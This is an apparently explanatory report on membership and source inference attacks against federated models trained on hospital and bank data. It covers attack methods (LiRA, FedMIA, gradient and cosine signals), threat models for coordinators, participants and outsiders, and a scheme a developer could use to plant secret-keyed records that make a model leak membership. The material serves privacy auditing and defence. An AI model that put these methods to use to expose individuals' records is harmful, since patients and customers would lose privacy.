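An attacker does sometimes start with even odds that a person's record was in the training data. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) describes an attacker who knows that someone took part in one of two medical studies, on different conditions, but not which one.

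Jayaraman and colleagues also showed that an attacker can sometimes identify members even when non-members far outnumber them. They added small amounts of random noise to a record and counted how often its loss rose. Training tends to leave a member near a low point of the loss, so almost any change makes the prediction worse. By combining this count with limits on the loss itself, they identified some members, and more than 90% of their accusations were correct even with ten non-members for every member. They tested the attack on models trained on shopping records and news articles. These models were easy targets because they were overfitted, with perfect accuracy on their training data but only 71% and 84% on new data.

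### Overfitting is sufficient but not necessary

Overfitting is sufficient for leakage, as Yeom and colleagues' formula shows, but not necessary, because an average gap close to zero can hide a few exposed people.

Suppose 1% of a hospital's patients resemble the unusual patient above and 99% resemble the typical one. Training on an unusual patient's record lowers its loss from about 0.31 to 0.02, but a typical patient's loss barely changes. Averaged over all patients, the gap in loss between training records and unseen ones is only about 0.007. The model would appear to generalise very well, but an attacker could still tell that many of the unusual patients were in the training data. Carlini and colleagues found two models with the same gap between training and test accuracy, one of which was 100 times as vulnerable to LiRA as the other.

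Accuracy can also hide overfitting that shows up in the loss. Jebreel and Sánchez trained a model on CIFAR-10 that correctly classified 99.9% of training photographs and 93.6% of new ones, but its average loss was 71 times as high on the new photographs. They found that this ratio of losses closely tracked LiRA's success. The ratio is therefore a useful warning sign that takes little computation, although, as an average, it can hide differences between individual records.

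Yeom and colleagues also proved that a malicious developer can make a model leak membership without overfitting. For every training record, the developer's software uses a secret key to generate a fake input and a fake answer, and adds them to the training data. Anyone with the key can generate the same fake input from a target's record and submit it to the model. If the model returns the fake answer, the target was almost certainly a member. The model behaves normally on real inputs, so testing its accuracy doesn't reveal the attack. When they tried this on image models, it reduced accuracy very little. A federation that uses a vendor's closed training software could not rule out this attack by measuring overfitting.

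### How realistic the tests are

Critics argue that these tests assume an unusually well-equipped attacker and a developer who is unusually careless. The attacker needs data similar to the training set, enough computing power to train reference models, and usually the correct answer for the target's record. For a diagnostic model, that answer is the diagnosis. An attacker who does not know it has to try several possibilities, and each attempt could produce a false positive.

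The other participants in a horizontal federation already hold data similar to the training records, and outsiders can sometimes use artificial records instead. Shokri and colleagues generated artificial shopping records by changing entries at random and keeping the changes that made the target model more confident. Using only these records, their attack on a model trained by Google's service was 90% accurate, compared with 94% using real data. They warned that the method may fail for complex inputs such as high-resolution images.

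Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA worked equally well when the attacker's data shared no records with the target's training set, but identified fewer members when the attacker's data came from a different source. Guessing the wrong model design made little difference. In one case, it lowered the true-positive rate from 5% to 4%. Pêra, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that attacks on tables, the form most hospital and bank records take, were more effective when the attacker's model was a different type from the target's. They also found that attacks on such data generally perform poorly, except against people whose records are unique.

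Reference models are more practical to train when they are small. Carlini and colleagues could train a CIFAR-10 model in six minutes, so training 256 of them one after another would take about 26 hours. The attacker can use the same reference models to test every record in their collection, and the benefit of adding more models tapers off after 64. For a model that takes weeks to train, an attacker could conceivably use RMIA with only one or two reference models, though the attack would be weaker.

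Jebreel and Sánchez raise a more serious objection, because they gave the attacker 256 reference models and similar data and still found much less leakage. They started with a CIFAR-10 model trained as in the original LiRA experiments, on which LiRA found 10.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Stronger standard measures against overfitting cut this to 2.7%. Transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on a large general image collection, cut it to 0.5%. Accuracy on new photographs rose at each step, from 93.6% to 94.1% and then 97.0%, so a developer would have reason to do both anyway.

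The attacker also had to choose a threshold without knowing who the members were. Earlier experiments had often set the threshold using the target model's own members and non-members, which a real attacker cannot do. Against the model with stronger measures, an attacker aiming for one false accusation per 100,000 non-members made 33 on average, with wide variation between models. If 1% of candidates were members, about 67% of accusations would be right, or about 49% if the model also used transfer learning.

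These results are less worrying for the average record in a carefully trained model, but they do not rule out harm to particular people. Even the 0.5% is five times what random flagging would find. It is also an average, so it could include a few patients whom the test exposes almost every time.

Jebreel and Sánchez also found that the flagged records change when a developer retrains the model. When two training runs differed only in their random starting points, about half of the records that the test flagged in either run were flagged in both. Across twelve runs, fewer than 8% were flagged every time. The ranking of records from most to least exposed was more stable, so a hospital deciding whom to protect should rank its records over several runs rather than rely on the list from one. The instability gives patients little protection, because the attacker tests the one model that the federation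 released, and that model may expose a record that another run would have hidden.

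## What each party to the training can see

An outsider has access only to the finished model. The institutions that train the model receive a new version of it every round, and the coordinator also receives what each institution sends. A hospital or bank joining a federation should therefore write down a *threat model*, a statement of who might attack, what they can see and what they can do. It should do this before training starts, because much depends on early choices such as who runs the server.

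### Four views of one round

In the colorectal cancer example, a single parameter moved from 0.40 to 0.43 in one round, after Cologne sent an update of +0.20, Essen +0.12 and Leipzig −0.10.

The coordinator sees all three updates and knows which hospital sent each one. It can add an update to the old parameters to get that hospital's own model, then run any test designed for a finished model. It can also store the updates and search them years later.

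A participant receives only the new value, 0.43, but it can subtract its own contribution. Leipzig accounted for −0.05 of a total change of +0.03, so Cologne and Essen together accounted for +0.08. They carry half the weight between them, so their average update was +0.16. Leipzig needs the case counts for this calculation, which partners in a joint study usually know. Leipzig can't tell how the +0.16 divides between the other two.

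If Leipzig and Essen *collude*, meaning that they share what they know, they can subtract both their contributions from the combined result and recover Cologne's update of +0.20 exactly. In any federation, all the participants but one can collude to recover the remaining participant's update this way. Hiding individual updates from the coordinator doesn't prevent this, because the colluders work from the combined result, which every participant receives. In a federation of two, each participant can recover the other's update alone.

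The coordinator might collude as well. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) assumes at first that it will not, because the servers of large federations tend to belong to big, heavily regulated organisations. An appendix drops this assumption and considers a coordinator that colludes with every participant but one. A small federation of banks should plan for such collusion, particularly if one of the banks runs the server. That bank would see every rival's updates and already hold payment records much like theirs, which an independent coordinator would have to find elsewhere.

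Someone who intercepts the connection between a hospital and the coordinator can see the same updates the coordinator receives from that hospital, so the participants should encrypt their connections.

### Watching and tampering

A *passive* attacker, also called honest-but-curious or semi-honest, follows the agreed procedure and studies what it legitimately receives. Bai and colleagues note that passive attacks are hard to detect because they don't affect the training. An *active* attacker changes what it sends. For example, it might worsen the model's fit to a particular record and watch whether another institution's training repairs it. A coordinator can also isolate a participant by leaving the others' contributions out of the model it sends back, so that the model fits that participant's records more closely.

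Tampering leaves evidence, because in ordinary federated averaging every participant should receive the same model. Two hospitals that compared their copies would discover that one of them had been isolated. Contracts and professional reputations also discourage tampering more among hospitals than among anonymous phone users.

Zheng and Li, in *CMI*, object that earlier researchers gave the tampering coordinator too many rounds in which to attack the same target. If each round involves a random tenth of the participants, the probability that a given participant takes part in all of 100 rounds is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and a coordinator that kept choosing the same one would arouse suspicion. They consider about 16 rounds realistic. The objection is sound for phones, but in a federation of a few hospitals everyone normally takes part in every round, so the target's repeated participation would not look suspicious.

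For most institutions, passive attacks deserve attention first. They require no forged messages, and a thief or a new owner could carry them out on stored updates, even if the coordinator that participants agreed to trust never does. The coordinator can prevent this later analysis with almost no effort by deleting each update after combining it with the others.

### Signals that build up over rounds

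Early in training, a model learns patterns that most records share, and its predictions improve for members and non-members alike. Later, more of the improvement comes from fitting the training records. A party that saves every version can therefore check whether the model's confidence in a patient's diagnosis keeps rising after its confidence about similar patients has levelled off. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the average losses of members and non-members moved much further apart after about 60 rounds, even when participants used defences. Reducing overfitting in the final model does not change the earlier versions, which every participant already has.

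The *size of the gradient* gives a second signal. A record's gradient shows how strongly the model would still change if it trained on that record, and training pushes this towards zero for members. For the weights in the last layer of a typical classifier, the size is

‖∇ℓ‖ = ‖p − y‖ · ‖h‖

where p is the list of predicted probabilities, y is the correct list (1 for the true diagnosis and 0 for the others), and h is the list of numbers that the last layer receives from the layers before it. Take a model with two possible diagnoses that gives the right one a probability of 98% for a member and 70% for a comparable non-member. The first factor is 0.028 for the member and 0.42 for the non-member. If h is the same size for both, the member's gradient is fifteen times smaller.

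The third signal is the direction of an update. Training on a record moves the parameters in a particular direction, and a hospital's update combines the movements from all its records. The attacker computes the cosine of the angle between the update and the movement the target record would cause. A cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated.

Suppose a hospital takes one step over n records whose gradients are equally long and all at right angles to one another. The cosine between the hospital's update and a record's gradient is then 1/√n for each member and 0 for a non-member at right angles to them all. It is 0.58 with three cases, as in Cologne, and 0.01 with 10,000, which is still about ten times the typical cosine of 0.001 between two random directions in a model with a million parameters. In practice, patients with the same disease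 produce similar gradients, and many local steps make each record's contribution harder to distinguish, so an attacker needs to know what cosine to expect from a hospital that never had the record.

### Coordinator against participant

*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) compared attacks by the coordinator and by a participant in federations of four participants. The experiments used small photographs, shopping records and discharge records from Texas hospitals. The attacker saved the model at five rounds of training and computed each record's gradients, its loss and the outputs of the model's layers. A neural network then learned to separate members from non-members using these values. The coordinator attacked each participant separately, while a participant could only test whether a record belonged to any of the other three.

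The table gives the share of correct answers, where guessing would score 50%. The photograph results are for AlexNet, an older image model.

| Data | Coordinator, passive | Coordinator, active | Participant, passive | Participant, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 85.1% | 92.1% | 73.1% | 76.3% |
| Shopping records | 72.4% | 82.5% | 65.8% | 69.8% |
| Hospital records | 66.4% | 71.7% | 62.4% | 66.4% |

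The coordinator did better than a participant on every dataset, but by only four points on hospital records when both were passive. On the photographs, a passive coordinator was right 57.4% of the time when it saved rounds 5 to 25 and 85.1% of the time when it saved rounds 100 to 300. A participant's success fell as the federation grew, from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five.

These figures established that federated training leaks membership, but they are average accuracies, so they are a poor guide to the risk for a particular patient. The attacker also started with a large advantage. In the hospital experiment, it learned from 4,000 records it already knew were members, while each participant trained on only 8,000.

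Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez removed that advantage in December 2025 and made the attack much simpler. Their attacker records the size of the target record's last-layer gradient each round and classifies the series with logistic regression, a basic statistical method. The coordinator learns what a member's series looks like by training a reference model on similar data alongside the federation. A participant can use the model it already trains on its own records every round.

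In a test of this attack with three participants holding 10,000 records each, a passive coordinator was right 89% of the time on photographs and an active one 93%, compared with 73% for a passive participant. On shopping records, the same three attackers were right 71%, 72% and 67% of the time. The attack lengthened the whole training run by only 32% to 62% for a coordinator and 5% to 31% for a participant.

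While preparing a comparison, researchers found a fault in the code of an earlier attack that tracks the model's confidence over rounds. The code shuffled the records differently in each round, so one patient's series contained other patients' values. After they rewrote the code, the attack's results fell below the published ones and nearly matched those of their own gradient-based attack. This may be because the first factor in the formula for the last-layer gradient depends only on the predicted probabilities. Gradients are still more widely useful, because an attacker can compute them even for a model that predicts a quantity, such as days in hospital, and reports no confidence.

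The evidence that coordinators are the greater threat is therefore strong for images and weaker for tables. On shopping records, the passive coordinator's test flagged 94% of members, but also about 52% of non-members, a figure calculated from the published scores. If one in a hundred candidate records were a member, only about 2% of the flagged records would be members. A radiology federation has a strong reason to hide individual updates from its coordinator. A bank with tabular records would benefit less from this step alone, because the other participants can infer nearly as much from the combined model.

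### The other participants as a comparison group

The coordinator does not have to train reference models to learn what an update looks like without a given record. If only one hospital can hold the record, the updates from all the others already show it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FedMIA*, built an attack on this observation:

1. In each round, the coordinator measures how well every participant's update lines up with the target record.
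2. It fits a bell curve to the values from all the participants except the one under suspicion.
3. It works out what share of that curve lies below the suspect's value.
4. It averages these shares over all the rounds and flags the record if the average passes a threshold.

In symbols, the score is

Λ = (1/T) Σₜ Φ((mₜ − μₜ) / σₜ)

where T is the number of rounds, mₜ is the suspect's value in round t, μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the others' values, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. This is a one-sided version of the likelihood-ratio test, with the other hospitals in place of models trained without the record.

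If the others average 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.004, and the suspect's value is 0.014, the share is 84%. This is weak evidence, because about one non-member in six would reach that share by chance. Chance tends to even out over rounds, so a non-member's average share should drift back towards 50% while a member's stays high.

Zhu and colleagues also discard any comparison value more than three standard deviations above the mean, in case it comes from the hospital that holds the record. With their usual ten participants, this step can't remove any values, because none of the nine comparison values can lie more than 2.83 standard deviations from their mean. This hardly matters, because if another hospital holds the record, its high value raises the mean and correctly makes the suspected hospital look less like the holder.

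On DermNet, a collection of photographs of skin diseases, the attack identified 62% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% when the participants trained AlexNet, and 32% when they trained ResNet18, a more modern design. A plain loss threshold identified 0.27% in both cases. These results are among the strongest evidence that a passive coordinator can identify individual patients' images in the training data with few false positives.

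The attack was even stronger when the participants' data differed. On everyday photographs whose classes were divided very unevenly among the participants, it found more than 98% of members at the same false-positive rate. But Zhu and colleagues point out that if a participant held only one class, an attacker could do well by looking at the label. In medicine, such an attacker could guess that a melanoma record came from the melanoma clinic.

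*United We Defend* distinguishes non-member records outside the federation from those that belong to another participant. A test that separates a hospital's member records from another participant's records may be detecting differences between hospitals. When only some participants protected their records, those records became harder to tell from records outside the federation but easier to tell from the unprotected participants' records. A hospital that adds protection when others do not should therefore check both comparisons.

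Adding participants makes membership inference harder for a fellow participant, as Nasr and colleagues found, because each institution contributes less to the combined model. But it made FedMIA, an attack run by the coordinator, more successful, probably because the coordinator had a larger comparison group. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that secure aggregation blocks FedMIA, since the coordinator then sees only the sum of the updates.

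### Naming the institution

In *source inference*, an attacker who already knows that a record is a member tries to determine which participant held it. *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) introduced the idea, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues extended it to other ways of exchanging updates in *Source Inference Attacks* (2023). The coordinator computes the record's loss under each participant's model and names the participant with the smallest loss. The calculation took seconds. Under their analysis, the named participant is also the most probable source if every participant was equally likely beforehand to hold the record.

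With ten participants, guessing which one held a record would be right 10% of the time. When the participants had similar photographs and made one pass over them per round, the attack was right 16.6% of the time. With ten passes it was right 51.1% of the time, because each model had fitted its own records more closely before the coordinator saw it. The attack was also more accurate when the data was divided unevenly, reaching its highest figure, 67.1%, on very unevenly divided shopping records. These results slightly overstate the attack's accuracy, because Hu and colleagues reported the best round of each run and a real attacker would not know which round that was.

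Identifying a record's source matters most when institutions serve different people. In the earlier example of three general hospitals and a cancer centre, a confirmed member of the federation had a 14.5% chance of having cancer. Suppose source inference points to the cancer centre and is right 60% of the time. The other 40% of patients come from the general hospitals, where 5% have cancer. The patient's chance of having cancer is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 62%. Wrong inferences can also do harm, because an insurer that acts on one will treat a general hospital patient as a cancer patient.

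Even an ordinary hospital's name hints at where a patient lives, as Bai and colleagues observe, and Hu and colleagues warn of discrimination against patients from a hospital in an area with many COVID-19 cases. A bank's name reveals where a customer keeps money. A creditor could use it to find an account, and a fraudster could use it to write a convincing message that appears to come from the bank. If the bank lends only to firms that others have refused, anyone who knows its name also learns something about the borrower's credit. Each use requires only the name, though nobody has documented such a case.

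Hu and colleagues consider source inference almost impossible for a fellow participant, because it sees only the combined model and knows little about who else is taking part. But hospitals sometimes announce their partners in a press release. In a federation of two, a participant can also isolate the other's update by subtracting its own from the combined result, and in a larger federation, participants can do the same if enough of them collude.

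One possible defence is to shuffle the updates so that the coordinator can't tell who sent which. But *IntraShuffler* (2026) explains that an institution's data give its updates persistent patterns, which an attacker may use to recognise the institution again. Even mixing individual parameters from different participants can fail if the attacker knows what the target's data look like and the target adds no noise of its own. A children's hospital or a mortgage bank might be easy to recognise.

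### One person in several institutions

A patient may have records at a family practice, a general hospital and a specialist clinic, all in the same federation. An attacker usually wants to know whether any of the patient's records were used in training, and may not have copies of those records. Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022) call this subject-level inference in *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*.

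The experiment used handwritten letters and digits by 3,500 people. Writing from half of these people was divided among the federation's 16 participants, and writing from the other half was kept out. For each person whose writing was included, half the samples, about 70 images, were used for training and the rest were reserved for the attacker. The attacker therefore had examples of that person's handwriting but none of the training images.

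The attack flags a person as part of the training data if enough of their samples have a loss below a threshold. It correctly flagged 89% of the people in the training data and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the others. The attacker set the threshold using 100 people whose membership was already known, but using five worked nearly as well. Following the loss over every round worked only slightly better than using the final model alone, so an outsider who can obtain the model's probabilities could run this attack too.

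Suri and colleagues also found that the attack worked better on the federated model than on models that the institutions trained alone, and about as well as on a model trained on pooled data. A hospital that tests only its own model could therefore underestimate the risk to a patient with records elsewhere in the federation, and it may not know that those records exist.

Handwriting is an easy case for the attack, because people write the same letter in much the same way each time. Suri and colleagues repeated the experiment on the lines of Shakespeare's characters, using a model that predicts the next letter, and the attack did no better than guessing because the characters' use of letters was too similar. Knolle and colleagues' results on emergency patients are another reason for caution, since training on a patient's earlier records seldom changed the predictions on later ones.

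In 720 simulated federations, the attack was no better than guessing in half and highly successful in some of the rest. The most exposed federations had records with 1,000 features, values that recurred from one record to the next, models with at least three hidden layers, and at least 20 rounds of training. Suri and colleagues compare recurring values to grocery purchases, and values that never exactly repeat to blood counts. By that reasoning, a bank customer who makes the same payments every month may be easier to detect than a patient with a series of blood tests.

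### The threat model in a table

The table assumes that the coordinator receives individual updates unless the participants hide them. An institution can copy the table, fill in the name of each party, and add what similar data that party holds.

| Party | What it sees | Strongest known inference | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive coordinator | Every participant's update in every round, and who sent it | Whether a named institution trained on a record (up to 62% of members found in skin images at a 0.1% false-positive rate), and which institution held a known member | Secure aggregation, and deletion of stored updates |
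| Active coordinator | The same, and how a participant's training responds to an altered model | The same with more certainty (72% accuracy on hospital records, against 66% when passive) | Comparing the models that participants receive, and differential privacy |
| Passive participant | The combined model in every round, from which it can subtract its own contribution | Whether any other participant trained on a record (62% accuracy on hospital records) | Differential privacy, and more participants |
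| Active participant | The same, and how the combined model responds to its altered updates | The same with more certainty (66% accuracy on hospital records) | Differential privacy, and checks for abnormal updates |
| All participants but one, with or without the coordinator | The last participant's update, even under secure aggregation | Whatever a coordinator could infer about that participant | Noise that the participant adds before sending its update |
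| Outsider | The finished model or its outputs | Whether the federation trained on a record, or on a person with many similar records | Differential privacy, and limits on outputs |

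## Finding the records most at risk

Two patients at the same hospital can face very different risks of being identified as part of the same model's training data. Rare records are usually more exposed than common ones. The risk also depends on how much information a record contains, how many records the same person contributed, how many people the training data cover and how large the model is. An institution can check most of these factors before it joins a federation.

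### The patient-level audit

In June 2026, Knolle and colleagues published one of the first audits of medical AI to measure the risk to each patient separately. They attacked models trained on seven clinical datasets, which included 21,799 electrocardiograms and 377,110 chest X-rays, according to Physics World. For comparison, they used reference models trained without the record being tested.

The attacks succeeded almost every time for some patients, even though their average success across all patients could look little better than guessing. These patients came disproportionately from groups that were under-represented in the data by disease, self-reported race, insurance, sex or imaging protocol. Someone with an ordinary illness could therefore be at risk because the hospital took the scan using a protocol that was rare in the data.

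DHInsights' *In AI training data, underrepresented populations face greater privacy risks* (2026) reports that in one emergency department dataset, records of Black patients were 31% more common among the highest-risk records than in the dataset as a whole. Records of cancer patients were 18% more common, and those of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were 126% more common.

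Knolle described the highest-risk records to Physics World as the top percentile. If the emergency department figures use the same cut-off, about 2.3% of Medicaid patients' records were in that percentile, compared with 1% of all records. A hospital that protected only over-represented groups, such as Medicaid patients, would therefore mostly protect people outside the top percentile, and would miss exposed patients in other groups.

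### Why the average looks safe

Researchers often sum up an attack by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. Suppose that a fraction f of members always score higher than every non-member, and that the attack can't tell the remaining members from non-members at all. Then

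AUC = f + (1 − f)/2 = ½ + f/2

If one member in a hundred is completely exposed, the AUC is 0.505. In a test with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, chance alone typically shifts the AUC by about 0.013, so the tester would see nothing unusual. Even if one member in ten is completely exposed, the AUC is only 0.55, which a hospital could easily take for a weak attack.

To measure the risk to one patient, a tester has to build many models, using that patient's record to train about half of them, and count how often the attack correctly guesses whether the record was used. This takes far more computing than measuring the attack's average success across all patients, which helps explain why earlier assessments of medical models missed the risk to individuals.

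### From one dataset to a federation

Knolle and colleagues studied models trained by one party that holds all the data. An outsider attacking a federation's finished model is in much the same position as their attacker, so a federated model's average will probably also hide exposed patients. It is harder to predict how many patients are exposed, and which ones.

Suppose ten hospitals each treat four patients with the same rare lung disease. The finished model draws on all 40 patients' records, so each patient is probably less exposed than in a model that one hospital trained alone. But a coordinator that receives each hospital's update separately can search for a patient among only four who have the disease. Joining a federation could therefore make these patients safer from outsiders but not from the coordinator.

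This follows from how federated averaging combines records, but a patient-level audit of a working hospital federation would have to confirm it. In *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability*, Truex, Liu and colleagues (2019) made the related argument that participants in a federation tend to hold data on different parts of the population, so some may take on more risk than others by joining. They did not test this in a federation.

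### Rare records

Truex and colleagues did test the effect of rarity in ordinary training. They trained decision trees to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, which fewer than a quarter of the people in the data did. As they let the trees grow deeper and overfit more, the attack became more accurate against the high earners than against people in general. They attribute the difference to members of a small class having fewer similar records to hide among.

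They also reported attacks on decision trees that sorted shoppers into types. The attack was right 82% of the time with 10 types and 96% of the time with 100, compared with 50% for guessing. This fits the same explanation, because each type has fewer shoppers when there are more types. However, a model with more types also returns a longer list of probabilities, which gives the attacker more information.

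In January 2026, Pêra and colleagues tested six attacks on nine tabular datasets and six types of model, with much less alarming results. The datasets ranged from 318 gallstone patients to 48,446 shoppers. Averaged over the models, the AUC for each dataset and attack ran from about 0.39 to 0.60, and most values were close to 0.5. On shoppers sorted into 20 types, the best attack had an average AUC of 0.53, whereas Truex and colleagues had reported 89% accuracy against a decision tree on a similar task. Pêra and colleagues limited their decision trees to ten levels, which leaves less room for memorising individuals and may explain part of the difference.

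Random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, were more exposed than logistic regression or a small neural network. Overfitting did not reliably predict how exposed a model was. One random forest's accuracy was more than 40 points lower on new records than on its training records, yet the online version of LiRA reached an AUC of only 0.51 against it. On a dataset of students, the gap was about 13 points and the AUC was nearly 0.60.

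Pêra and colleagues also split the data among three participants and attacked the finished federated model as an outsider. Most attacks did about as well as guessing. Federated XGBoost models resisted attack better than centralised ones, but some of them had also learned much less. On the shopper data, accuracy on new records fell from 84% to 31%. Logistic regression and neural networks kept most of their accuracy when federated, and attacks on them stayed weak.

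The most worrying result from Pêra and colleagues concerns *single-outs*, people whose combination of basic attributes is unique in the dataset. Against XGBoost trained centrally on COVID-19 patients, one attack flagged 99.7% of the single-outs in the training data as members. The paper gives no false-positive rate for this attack. The model correctly classified 99.7% of its training records and 69% of new ones, so flagging every record it classified correctly would catch almost all members but also about 69% of non-members.

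There is also little to compare the single-outs with. The dataset's size and split imply that about 334 members went into the test, and 330 of them were single-outs. The student dataset had only eight single-outs. The experiment does not establish that single-outs are more exposed than other people, although the results on minority groups make it plausible.

Age, gender, the date of the first positive test and the number of days in hospital were enough to make almost every patient in the COVID-19 experiment unique. A hospital that ranked its records by uniqueness alone would therefore give nearly all of them the same rank, so it needs to measure how far each record is from the others.

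### Long and detailed records

The more a record contains, the more details a model can memorise and an attacker can check. In *De-identification is not enough*, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) tested this on a model that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, which they trained on 8,066 de-identified summaries. Their membership inference attack reached an AUC of 0.79, and its true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by 47 percentage points.

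Removing names did not prevent this, because an attacker can remove the names from its own copy too. Shortening the summaries helped somewhat. When Sarkar and colleagues cut the maximum length from 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 1,500, the difference between the two rates fell to 39 points. But the model's coding accuracy also fell, from 0.71 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

These results are strong evidence that de-identified text can leak membership, but weaker evidence of harm. Sarkar and colleagues do not report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, so it is unclear how many patients an attacker could identify with confidence. A discharge summary also normally states the diagnosis, so an attacker who already has the summary would learn little more from membership.

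*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) compared models that forecast brain activity with models that forecast household electricity use. The brain recordings had three channels with a reading every four milliseconds, while the electricity data had one reading an hour. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 7.4% of the members among the brain records and 2.2% among the electricity records. Johansson and colleagues think the extra channels and finer timing contributed to this difference, but brain signals also vary more from person to person than electricity use does, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

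They also found that individual electricity records generally became easier to identify as the model forecast further ahead. A longer forecast contains more values for the attacker to compare with the actual ones.

Extra fields don't always add much risk, though. The shopping dataset in Pêra and colleagues' study had 600 fields per person, and attacks on it still performed close to guessing. Extra fields add risk if the model fits their peculiarities, which is more likely when it is trained on few people's records.

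### Several records of one person

A patient with many visits is more exposed because the model trains on that person's data repeatedly and the attacker can combine weak evidence from several records.

Suppose that including a person in the training data raises the attack's score on each of their records by d standard deviations. If the person has n records and the scores vary independently, adding up the scores gives a difference of

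D = d√n

In the earlier likelihood-ratio example, this difference was 3 for the unusual patient and 0.2 for the typical one. A person with 225 records like the typical patient's would have a combined difference of 0.2 × √225 = 3, and would be as exposed as the unusual patient. Real records from one person resemble each other, so their scores are not independent and the combined difference would be lower.

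Johansson and colleagues found a strong example of this effect. They cut each person's brain recording into 14,881 overlapping pieces and trained a forecasting model on the pieces from 20 people. LiRA identified only 7.4% of the pieces at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In each of five runs, when it combined all the pieces from each person, it identified all 20 people in the training data and flagged none of the 20 others.

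The attacker had unusually good conditions. It held all of each person's pieces, although the attack remained strong with a small fraction of them, and it trained its reference models on data from the same people. When it had to use other people's data instead, the best attack found 42% of members without a false positive. On household electricity data, the best attacks found 73% of members in the easier setting and 13% in the harder one. Each run had only 20 non-members, so finding no false positives is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 14%.

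A hospital that tests records one at a time could seriously underestimate the risk to patients with long histories. Someone on dialysis three times a week contributes more than 150 records a year, each probably unremarkable on its own.

### Small sites and large models

A small site exposes its patients more because each record accounts for a larger share of the update, as Cologne's three cases did. Johansson and colleagues found the same tendency in their electricity data, where attacks weakened as the number of households in training increased from 10 to 20 to 40.

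Other results do not fit this pattern. When Sarkar and colleagues halved the number of discharge summaries, the difference between the true- and false-positive rates fell from 47 to 38 points, although one would expect it to rise. The attacker may also have had fewer examples to learn from. No attack averaged more than 0.52 on Pêra and colleagues' data from 318 gallstone patients. A small dataset is therefore a reason to suspect higher risk, but attacks on it may still fail.

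A small specialist clinic may be easier to attack, and membership in its data may reveal more about a patient. Ben Glocker, who worked on the patient-level audit, warns in Ntumba's account for Imperial College London that membership reveals more when a model is trained on data from a single hospital's patients.

The evidence on large models is more consistent. Knolle and colleagues found that the number of highly exposed patients rose substantially with model capacity. DHInsights reports an increase from 1 patient in 10,000 to 1 in 10, although it gives the first figure for the "smallest datasets", which appears to be a slip for the smallest models. By the formula above, this increase would raise the AUC only from 0.50005 to 0.55 if the attack did no better than chance on all other patients.

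Knolle's explanation is that more sophisticated models analyse their data more deeply, which produces the small changes in predicted probability that attacks use. In the brain recordings, a larger and more accurate forecasting model exposed all the members, while a smaller one exposed about 41% under the best attack. A federation that upgrades to a larger model should therefore not rely on a ranking made with the old one.

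### Payments, defaults and trades

The same features appear in financial data, but there is much less evidence about how far they raise the risk. A weekly supermarket payment resembles thousands of others, while a company's purchase of an office building may resemble nothing else in a bank's records. If a bank discards most ordinary payments to balance their number against the number of frauds, it can put the remaining ones at greater risk because fewer similar records are left in the data.

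Large companies default so rarely that a lender may have only a handful of such cases in any industry. The high earners in Truex and colleagues' experiment are the nearest tested equivalent, but they were far more common, making up almost a quarter of the data. Truex and colleagues also describe an attacker who uses a lender's online service to find out whether someone applied for a loan. A competitor could train the shadow models on its own customers' data. They did not test this scenario on loan records.

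*Training data membership inference via Gaussian process meta-modeling* (2025) tests an attack directly on fraud data. The researchers took all 492 frauds and an equal number of ordinary payments from a set of 284,807 card payments, then trained XGBoost on 60% of this sample. The attack reached an AUC of 0.96 and a true-positive rate of 60% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

However, the attack classified batches of payments, so it does not show whether anyone could find a single payment. The results come from 40 member and 40 non-member batches, too few to measure a false-positive rate of 1%. The attack also used the average and spread of the values in each batch, and all the non-member batches came from the same held-out fifth of the data. It may therefore have learned to recognise that fifth rather than anything XGBoost had memorised.

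*FedGraph-VASP* (2026) comes closer to a working federation, describing a system in which institutions detect money laundering together by exchanging embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise transactions and their connections. An attacker trying to reconstruct the transactions could recover only about a third of the variation in their features, but a membership attack using shadow models reached an AUC of 0.95. A system can therefore hide much of what a transaction contains and still reveal that it was in the training data. The AUC is an average, and it could be very different in a federation that exchanges ordinary model updates instead of embeddings.

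Researchers have hardly tested membership inference on models trained on orders or trades. Johansson and colleagues list financial transactions among the kinds of data that future work on forecasting models should cover. The nearest evidence comes from *Atlas-X Equity Financing* (2024), which concerns the inventory lists that a bank shares with its clients. Someone could combine the totals in these lists with regulatory filings and market gossip to work out a hedge fund's trades. As with the pooled DNA, the leak comes from shared totals rather than a trained model.

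Thinly traded instruments are still an obvious place to look for exposed records. Suppose a bond traded 12 times during the training year and one fund made nine of those trades. Most of what the model learned about that bond would come from the fund. In a stock with 90,000 trades, nine trades would make almost no difference. A fund that follows one strategy every day might also be easy to detect from its combined trades, as people were from their brain recordings, even if each trade looked ordinary. A broker could test both predictions on its own data.

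### Ranking an institution's own records

An institution can combine these features into a ranking without sharing any records:

1. Group the records by the person or firm they concern. A bank should combine all of a customer's accounts, and a broker should also group trades by strategy.
2. Measure how unusual each record is. Put the fields on comparable scales and calculate the distance from each record to the tenth-nearest record that belongs to someone else. Ignoring a person's own records matters, because a patient with a rare disease and 50 similar visits would otherwise look common.
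3. List the small groups. Count the people in each combination of outcome, demographic group and method of collection, and mark any group with fewer than about 20 people.
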